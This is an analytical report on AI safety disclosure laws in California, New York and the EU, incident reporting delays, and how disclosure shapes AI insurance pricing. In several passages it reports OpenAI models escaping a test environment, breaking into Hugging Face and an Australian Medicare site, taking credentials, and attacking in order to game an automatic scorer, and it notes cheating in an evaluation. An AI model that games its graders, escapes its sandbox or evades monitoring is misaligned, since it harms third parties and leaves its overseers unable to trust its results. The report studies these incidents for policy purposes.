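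The disclosure rules also leave a gap around updates. California and New York require a new report for a new version if it is "substantially modified", and the developer's own framework explains how that is decided. A model can change considerably under the same name, as Mythos Preview did between checkpoints. EU signatories must update their report if a change materially undermines their case for accepting the risk. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they generally send a new report at least every six months.

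### Which incidents count

The deadlines look strict, especially New York's, but the definition of an incident matters more. Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
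3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

The list does not include a theft of weights that hurts nobody, even though such a theft could give criminals a frontier model without safeguards and be the most important event of the year for a cyber insurer.

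The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a harder case. Assuming it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, only the fourth form could apply. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, and lawyers could argue over whether its designers meant to elicit deception as well as hacking. The EU code is much clearer. It has signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

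The EU also asks for more detail. Its first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and the final one adds a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. California's form has four fields: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Neither state's form has a field for the cost, so even an insurer that obtained every report would have a better idea of frequency than of severity.

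New York's reports will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The Act doesn't let insurers read the reports, but the department could use them to decide what to ask insurers about their exposure to AI. No other authority in the table could do this. The department can also write new rules, and the Act specifically mentions rules on further reporting or publication after a critical incident.

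### One model's year

Suppose a developer with revenue of $5 billion operates in both states and has signed the EU code. It starts using a new model internally in January 2027 and releases it in May.

| Date | Event | What authorities receive | What an insurer could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Staff begin using the model throughout the company | Nothing yet | The developer's general framework, which may not mention this model |
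| 31 March | The developer completes a quarterly review of internal use | California and New York: a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Nothing new |
| 3 May | The developer releases the model | EU: the full report, or an interim one | A report with summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| 1 July | An update makes the model better at hacking | EU: a revised report, if the update undermines the case for accepting the risk | A new report, if the developer considers the change substantial |
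| 8 September | The developer learns that an unsupervised agent using the model broke into a payroll company, causing $300 million in damage and injuring nobody | Nothing yet | Press reports and the victim's own statements, if there are any |
| 13 September | The EU's five-day deadline expires | EU: a first incident report | Nothing new |
| Early 2028 | Officials in both states compile their annual reports | Governors and lawmakers: anonymised information that leaves this incident out | The same, if officials publish it |

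The interim report in May accommodates developers who want to release a model quickly. If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, it can first accept an outline of the reasons for release and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. A model could therefore be in use for three weeks before anyone outside the company has the full evaluation results.

The September incident is not reportable in either state because the damage is too small. If it had cost $1.2 billion, the developer would have had to tell New York by 11 September and California by 23 September, but an insurer would still have had nothing new to read. The states' annual reports would eventually have included the incident without naming the developer or the model. Those reports begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, and both laws require officials only to send them to the governor and lawmakers.

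The payroll company's insurer would learn of the attack when the company filed a claim, but perhaps not which model was responsible. Another insurer, with 500 other clients using that model, might never learn of the attack.

### What developers and evaluators publish anyway

Developers published system cards before any of these laws required a release report, and SB 53 and RAISE let them put the required information in the card. A card that describes particular tests goes beyond the legal minimum, as do many of the details that outside evaluators publish.

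For example, AISI's December 2026 account of the Astra models on Zero Energy included the typical cost of a run and disclosed the router error, though none of these laws required either. It did not include a success rate with safeguards on, which an insurer would need to estimate the risk from the public versions.

A developer summarising METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported only one of its three very different time horizons and left out the cheating that explained the differences.

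California's legislature found that the major developers had made voluntary frameworks a norm, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. It gave these gaps as a reason for SB 53.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that address each safety measure in the code's third draft. This can show which duties developers had already accepted in public, but not whether they fulfilled them. The final code also differs from that draft, with 10 safety commitments instead of 16. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. Outsiders will find incident reports much harder to assess than system cards, because they can't distinguish a developer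 that had no incidents from one that concealed them.

Whistleblowers may be the best check on what developers disclose. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. RAISE has no such protection (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

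Enforcement has had little time to develop. New York can't penalise anyone before January 2027, and by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, so an insurer misled by a false risk report can't sue under SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53's first year, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state.

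The state laws may also not last in their current form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a light national standard, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Both states can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of each federal report, but California's law doesn't require one.

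### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Security is the strongest reason for secrecy. A full account of how a model broke into a company could help the next attacker, particularly if other companies haven't fixed the same flaw. California's legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law because it found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

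Publishing an incident's date, the type of victim, the cost and the model's name would rarely help an attacker, and these facts are most of what an insurer needs. Publishing the technical explanation is much more dangerous, and an insurer can usually do without it. California's law exempts the whole incident report from public disclosure, though the state could withhold only the technical details and publish the rest.

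Trade secrets are a reasonable concern too, since evaluation results can reveal how a developer trained its model or what it plans to release. Both states therefore allow redactions, and the developer must describe and justify each one as far as it can without exposing what the redaction protects. Readers can see that something is missing, but they can't tell whether the developer removed a training method or an embarrassing result.

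Developers also worry that incident reports could expose them to lawsuits. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm cautions that this has yet to be proven in practice. Even without an admission, a report could help a claimant if, for example, its root-cause analysis shows that staff had known for a month that a filter was failing. Confidential reporting may therefore produce franker reports, provided that courts don't later make developers hand them over.

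California's legislature expected transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust, which is an argument for wider access. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, under rules like the American ones for cyber incidents. Those rules give listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after deciding it is material. If the payroll company were listed in America, investors and insurers would probably learn of the attack from the company within days, while the developer's report stayed confidential.

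For less serious events, they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the NASA system that pilots use to report near misses that might otherwise go unrecorded. They also want insurers to pool their incident data. An insurer with 20 AI claims may learn little from them alone, but 30 such insurers would have 600. Pooling needs no new disclosure law, but insurers would have to agree on what counts as an incident and give up any advantage their private data gives them.

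### What an insurance application adds

Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under either state law. The investment firm with the pension agent has no duty to publish its agent's error rate or tell either state's AI office about a mistake. But insurance law does require it to deal honestly with its insurer.

In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of its risk before it buys cover. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to offer cover and on what terms. The Act expects the business to make a reasonable search, so it can't plead ignorance just because it has never examined its AI system.

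Suppose the pension agent's insurer charges $68,000 on the basis of two serious errors per 10,000 conversations, but the firm's own records show four. The insurer would have charged $136,000 for that rate. What happens after a $40,000 claim depends on why the firm kept quiet:

- If it was careless, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion to the missing premium, and pays $20,000.
- If it was careless and the insurer would have refused the risk altogether, the insurer can reject every claim but must return the premium.
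- If it acted deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can reject every claim and keep the premium.

Disclosure duties in the United States vary by state and type of policy. Applicants generally have to answer the insurer's questions truthfully, but have less of a duty to volunteer other information. If a material answer was false, the insurer can often void the policy from the start. An insurer whose form never mentions AI will find it hard to object that a client didn't disclose its AI agent, which is one reason silent cover persists.

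Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask about safeguards, AI governance and staff's understanding of AI, and that industry bodies draft standard application forms. They cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature approach to governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it appears. But a client will probably say yes if an underwriter asks whether it manages AI well. If the underwriter asks how many of the last 10,000 conversations contained a serious error, the client has to give a figure, and it could lose its cover if that figure is false.

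A developer that applies for liability insurance may have to reveal far more than it publishes. The redactions in SB 53 and RAISE apply to published documents, and the confidentiality rules mainly bind the officials who receive reports. Neither stops a developer from showing an insurer its internal-use assessments under a confidentiality agreement. Under the British test, an assessment that found a safeguard often failed would almost certainly be material. In a later dispute, the insurer could ask a court for the unredacted text, which both laws require developers to keep for five years.

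This doesn't help the investment firm's insurer much. The firm can disclose only what it knows or could reasonably find out, and the developer has no duty to show customers its unpublished tests. An insurer that wants to see those tests would have to ask the developer directly, and the developer could refuse.

Publishing evaluation results can also shift responsibility to the insurer. Under the British Act, a client need not disclose what an insurer in that line of business would reasonably be expected to know. If a developer reports in a system card that a popular model often follows malicious instructions hidden in documents, an insurer that specialises in AI may struggle to argue that a client should have disclosed it.

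The duty of fair presentation applies when a business buys, renews or changes its cover. Between those points, it has to report new developments only if the policy says so, although liability policies usually require prompt notice of a claim. Under this duty, a developer that renewed on 1 September would not have to tell its insurer about the payroll attack until the following year, but one that renewed on 1 October would have to disclose it straight away.

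## How disclosure changes the accuracy and timing of a price

Three investment firms want cover for AI agents that answer questions about pensions. Each agent handles as many conversations as the one in the earlier pricing example, so each serious error per 10,000 conversations adds $20,000 a year to the expected loss. The three agents make one, three and five such errors per 10,000 conversations, so their expected annual losses are $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges every firm the average, $60,000, before expenses.

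If three firms have expected losses of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000, an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each the average, $60,000. The first firm can save $40,000 by showing its test result and paying $20,000. The insurer then knows that the other two average $80,000 and raises their price to match. Now the second firm can save $20,000 by showing its result. The insurer can then charge the third firm $100,000 without seeing its result. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about what they are selling. The best sellers reveal their quality first, and the rest follow because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

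Voluntary disclosure works only if firms can easily show their results, the insurer can verify them, and the insurer knows that every firm has results. When these conditions aren't met, insurers may need disclosure laws.

### When firms stay silent

Suppose showing a result costs money, because the firm has to hire a tester and give it access to the system.

| Cost of showing a result | Firms that show one | Price for silent firms | Average pricing error per firm |
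|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | First and second | $100,000 | None |
| $20,000 to $40,000 | First only | $80,000 | $13,300 |
| Over $40,000 | None | $60,000 | $26,700 |

If the test costs $25,000, the second firm would pay $85,000 in total if it disclosed and $80,000 if it didn't, so it stays silent and overpays for insurance by $20,000. An insurer could make disclosure the less expensive option by contributing $6,000 towards the test. Trout and colleagues similarly recommend that underwriters charge meaningfully lower premiums to clients that allow testers deeper access.

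Silence is also harder to interpret when some firms have never tested their agents. Suppose there are many firms of each kind and half of each kind have a test result. Tested firms with one or three errors disclose their results. Tested firms of the third, riskiest kind stay silent, and the insurer can't distinguish them from untested firms. The right price for all the silent firms is then $70,000, so the riskiest tested firms underpay by $30,000 and the untested firms overpay by $10,000 on average. The insurer can fix much of this by asking on the application form whether the firm has tested its agent.

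A safe firm that can't prove it is safe may go without cover. If the first firm leaves, the average loss of the remaining two is $80,000, the same as when the first firm disclosed, but the safest firm now has no insurance. Trout and colleagues consider this a serious danger for AI cover because similar-looking systems can differ so much. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several developers' models. The results varied greatly among models of similar ability and age, apparently because some had much better safeguards.

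### Choosing which result to show

Even a genuine result can mislead an insurer if the client chose which result to disclose. The third firm's agent averages five errors per 10,000 conversations, but it has a 27% chance of making three or fewer in any one test of that size. It would then look no worse than the second firm's agent. If the firm runs five tests and discloses only the best, the chance rises to 79%. The best of the five will average about 2.6 errors, so an insurer that based its price on that result would charge roughly half the right amount.

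*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the paper. Testing 27 variants is fine, and a developer should probably test more than one, but it becomes a problem when readers see one score and don't know about the other 26.

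Extra tests make the price more accurate if the tester sends every result straight to the insurer, or if the client registers its tests before running them. The insurer can then base the price on all the test conversations together.

### Training to the published test

Contamination can also be deliberate. Suppose the third firm trains its agent on the published questions until the agent makes one error per 10,000 in the test but still makes four with real customers. An insurer that relies on the score will charge $20,000 for an expected loss of $80,000. Insurers will eventually notice and charge every firm with that score more. If half of the agents with the top score are like the third firm's, the right price is $50,000, and the first firm loses most of its discount.

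Car makers have responded to insurers' crash tests by strengthening their cars, but sometimes only on the side they knew would be tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing how cars fare when the driver's-side front corner hits an obstacle. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did as well.

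But Trout and colleagues credit the same institute's ratings with much of the 27% fall in the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover between 1995–1999 car models and 2010–2016 models. Designing a car to pass a test is fine if the only practical way to pass is to make it safer. That is a reason to keep an AI agent's test questions secret, change them often, and check its score against a sample of real conversations. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good, so the tester could publish questions once it has replaced them.

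### Not testing at all

The risk of lawsuits can discourage a firm from testing its AI agent. Suppose a test costs $10,000 and reduces the firm's expected claims by $20,000, for a net gain of $10,000. There is also a 10% chance that the test finds a fault and the agent harms a customer before the firm can repair it. If the test report then adds $120,000 to the settlement because it shows that the firm knew about the fault, testing costs the firm another $12,000 on average. The firm would save $2,000 by not testing, but it would miss faults that it could have repaired.

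An insurer that pays the settlement may share this preference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites critics' examples of insurers that encouraged clients to avoid liability by hiding information or complying only superficially. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will ever persuade developers to disclose near misses that could damage their reputations, and think only governments can correct this incentive.

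Fear of lawsuits is also a limited excuse for not testing. A claimant's lawyer can argue that putting an untested agent in front of customers was negligent, and an insurer can refuse to cover it. Neither helps if the firm runs a shallow test that is unlikely to find anything, so the insurer would have to specify the test.

In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began pooling confidential records of past claims in the Closed Claims Project, and used them to work out which practices were safer. Doctors who adopted those practices got premium reductions of 15–25%. Deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and premiums fell substantially even though the average payment per paid claim rose. Trout and colleagues say that many regard the project as a major cause of the improvement. Better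 equipment surely helped too. The records were useful to insurers even though they weren't public, and doctors had less to fear from sharing them because the claims had closed.

### News that comes before the cover

Some disclosures make prices more accurate but leave clients worse off. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million next year, and can insure against it for $10,000. Before they buy, someone publishes a perfect test that shows which ten will have the loss. Insurers will now charge those ten $1 million each, and the other 990 have nothing to insure. Total losses are still $10 million and every price is exactly right, but none of the hospitals has any insurance.

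The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in 1971. As his argument predicts, insurers commonly stop selling new storm cover when a hurricane approaches and wait until it has passed. A milder version of the problem affects the three investment firms. A cautious firm that doesn't yet know which kind of agent it will get might prefer to pay a certain $60,000 than face an equal chance of paying $20,000, $60,000 or $100,000.

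The argument is much weaker if clients can act on the news. If each of the ten hospitals could prevent its loss by spending $200,000, the test would save $8 million. Firms can act on most AI test results by repairing the agent, restricting what it may do or replacing it. If the third firm could spend $30,000 to reduce its errors from five to one, it would gain $50,000 in the first year from learning that it was the riskiest.

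A hospital is less able to respond when criminals get a new model, because some of its equipment is hard to update. Buying insurance before an alarming evaluation is published protects it from an immediate price rise. If the evaluation appears on 15 December, a hospital that renewed on 1 December keeps its old price for more than 11 months, while one that renews on 1 January may pay more immediately. The second hospital would have been better off with a longer policy.

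### How much changes in a year

The longer a policy runs, the more time the insurer's price has to become outdated. Hoffman and Uddagiri report that underwriters keep asking them how to price a risk that can change the day after cover begins.

The length of task an AI agent can complete gives a rough idea of how fast its capabilities grow. At one doubling every four months, that length grows eightfold during an annual policy. If expected losses rise with the 0.3 power of task length, they would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times, as high at the end of the policy as at the start, and would average 39% above their starting level over the year. An insurer that based its premium on the first day's risk would collect $100,000 for every $139,000 of expected claims.

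The 0.3 is invented to show the arithmetic. The real relationship is unmeasured, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Assumed power | Loss rate at the end of the year, compared with the start | Average over the year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 11% higher |
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 39% higher |
| 1 | 8 times | 237% higher |

The exponent could even be negative for ordinary mistakes, since incidents per unit of use seem to have fallen while agents became more capable. It could also differ between a customer-service agent, which does short tasks, and a coding agent that works alone overnight.

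If the insurer knew the power was 0.3, it could charge $139,000 on the first day and keep the annual policy, so steady growth isn't a good reason for shorter policies. Shorter policies are more useful against surprises, such as a new model that turns out to be much riskier than expected from the trend.

### Shorter terms, repricing and new-model clauses

Suppose a firm's policy starts on 1 January with an expected loss of $100,000 a year. On 1 March the firm moves its agent to a new model, which doubles the rate of loss. Expected losses for the year come to $183,300. In the table, the insurer learns of the change at once and charges only for expected claims.

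| Contract | Premium collected | Expected losses the insurer doesn't charge for | Expected losses without cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at a fixed price | $100,000 | $83,300 | None |
| Two six-month policies | $150,000 | $33,300 | None |
| Four three-month policies | $175,000 | $8,300 | None |
| One year, with repricing after 60 days' notice | $166,700 | $16,700 | None |
| One year, with no cover for a new model until the insurer approves it, which takes a month | $166,700 | None | $16,700 |

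Three-month policies bring the price closest to the risk without leaving a gap in cover, but they require four assessments a year. If each assessment costs $20,000, the three extra ones cost $60,000 and improve the premium collected by $75,000. In a year with no surprise, the insurer spends the $60,000 and gains nothing. The client also loses much of what it wanted from insurance, because bad news can raise its price every three months.

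Repricing during the policy is cheaper if the insurer can automate it, as it could with the usage-based premiums that Trout and colleagues favour. According to partners of the lead author's company, AI use typically jumps when a business moves from a trial to full operation. The premium would rise with that use, but it would not rise if a new model made twice as many errors in the same number of conversations.

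A new-model clause deals with that case, provided both sides can tell what counts as a new model. Providers may improve a model without renaming it, and clients' software often updates itself. Hoffman and Uddagiri describe an attacker who published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models, and so reached any system set to install the latest version automatically. A client with such a system might breach its clause without anyone at the firm deciding to change anything. The clause would be fairer if it applied only to changes the client chose or knew about, and if the old cover stayed in force for a few weeks while the insurer reviewed them.

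None of this suits the hospital's cyber policy, because the hospital doesn't choose which model criminals use. A clause that suspended cover whenever a more dangerous model came out would leave the hospital uninsured just when it needed cover. For this kind of risk, the insurer has to choose between writing shorter policies, reserving a right to reprice, and charging a higher loading from the start.

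### How long the news takes

The contracts in the table work only if the insurer hears about the change. Two incidents in 2026 show how long that can take. In both, OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. One was the July attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site.

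| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Peaked 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew that its models had done it | 20 July, 7 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| OpenAI first notified the Australian government | – | 10 September, 83 days later |
| Public learned of the intrusion | 16 July, 3 days later | 24 September, 97 days later |
| Public learned of OpenAI's part | 21 July, 8 days later | 24 September, 97 days later |
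| Fuller account | 26 August, 44 days later | 23 November, 157 days later |

The Hugging Face dates come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and delays in that case are counted from 13 July. Most of the Medicare dates come from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the date of the public announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Some reports date the Medicare intrusion to 18 June, the date in America at the time. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of OpenAI's email gives 84 days, but the delay was 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

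The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face quickly because Hugging Face noticed it and said so. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July and learned only three days later that its own agents were responsible. Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion into its systems, so disclosure depended on OpenAI, which found the intrusion only while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack.

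OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first read the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email.

A legal deadline would have removed only part of this delay. The European code's five-day deadline, for example, runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved. Under a similar rule, the government would have heard by 17 August at the latest, 59 days after the intrusion. Better monitoring could have saved more time than a stricter deadline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs of its models breaking out of their test environments.

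The delay is even longer for an insurer. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, about 27% of annual policies renewed in the 97 days between the Medicare intrusion and the announcement. A policy that renewed the day before the announcement will keep its old price until late September 2027, 15 months after the intrusion. Delay also reduces the benefit of short policies. If the insurer in the earlier example had learned of the new model 83 days late, on 23 May, it would have collected $150,000 from its three-month policies, no more than from its six-month ones.

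One intrusion that exposed no patient records shouldn't change prices much, but the number of incidents still unknown is a larger concern. An underwriter who counted such incidents at the end of July would have included the one at Hugging Face but missed the one at Medicare. Actuaries usually correct for late reports by scaling up the known count. If 40% of incidents normally come to light within two months, an insurer that knows of four should assume there were ten. This method works when reporting delays follow a regular pattern, but OpenAI found these incidents through a one-off search. It has since extended its review to tests going back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), so the count for past months may rise again.

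### Early reports and accurate ones

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Both incidents show that partial information can be wrong in ways that matter to an insurer.

In its 10 September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. Later that month, the company published a list of what the model had done at each Australian site. According to the list, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. An intruder with credentials may be able to return or reach other systems, so an insurer covering the agency would have judged the two versions very differently.

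In its first account of the Hugging Face attack, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models involved was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, it explained that this model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. An underwriter assessing OpenAI's next product would have found the first account much more worrying.

The explanation of the attack changed too. In July, OpenAI said its models had been looking for the answers to a hacking test. In August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. The models spent most of their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept those answers as proper solutions, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects which safeguard deserves a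 discount. Keeping test answers off the internet would help if the models were looking for answers, but it would do little if they were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

These corrections are not a good reason to wait until August, because an insurer could already have learned on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into a real company, and that much turned out to be right. It could have raised its loading for uncertainty then and revised it when the full reports came out. An insurer mostly needs to know from an early report which statements are firm and when the next update will come. OpenAI added dated updates to the original page on 28 July, 29 July and 26 August, which made the changes easy to follow.

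### Did breach-notification laws improve cyber prices?

Cyber insurance should be the best place to look for evidence that mandatory reporting helps. California's SB 1386, which took effect in 2003, required organisations to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, and every other American state eventually passed a similar law. Trout and colleagues say that these laws and later reporting rules should produce more of the data insurers need, but they don't measure whether prices became more accurate.

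Every state had a breach notification law by 2018, but insurers were still charging far too little when ransomware surged, and American cyber prices nearly doubled in 2021. Among the 20 largest cyber insurers, the gap between the loss ratios of the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. All of them could read the same breach notices, so the better insurers must have had some other advantage or been lucky. Large insurers set up a company to pool their cyber data in 2021, 18 years after the California law took effect, which suggests that public notices hadn't given them the information they needed.

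The laws may still have helped pricing, because prices might have been even worse without them. But they were meant to warn customers that someone may have their data, so a breach notice needn't say what the breach cost or how the attacker got in. A ransomware attack that stops a hospital working may not require a notice if no personal data leaks.

The evidence about harm is better. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted data breach disclosure laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Fewer thefts should lower premiums but won't necessarily make them more accurate, because an insurer could overcharge careful clients and undercharge careless ones as badly as before.

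Researchers can't easily repeat that comparison for prices. The premium data that Trout and colleagues chart begins in 2016, when nearly every state already had a law, so almost none of it predates the laws. AI reporting rules are new enough to avoid this problem if insurers record both the losses they expect and the losses they pay. In New York, insurers' forecasts for policies sold in 2026 could serve as the baseline, although any improvement would have to come through the state's insurance supervisor, because insurers won't see the reports.
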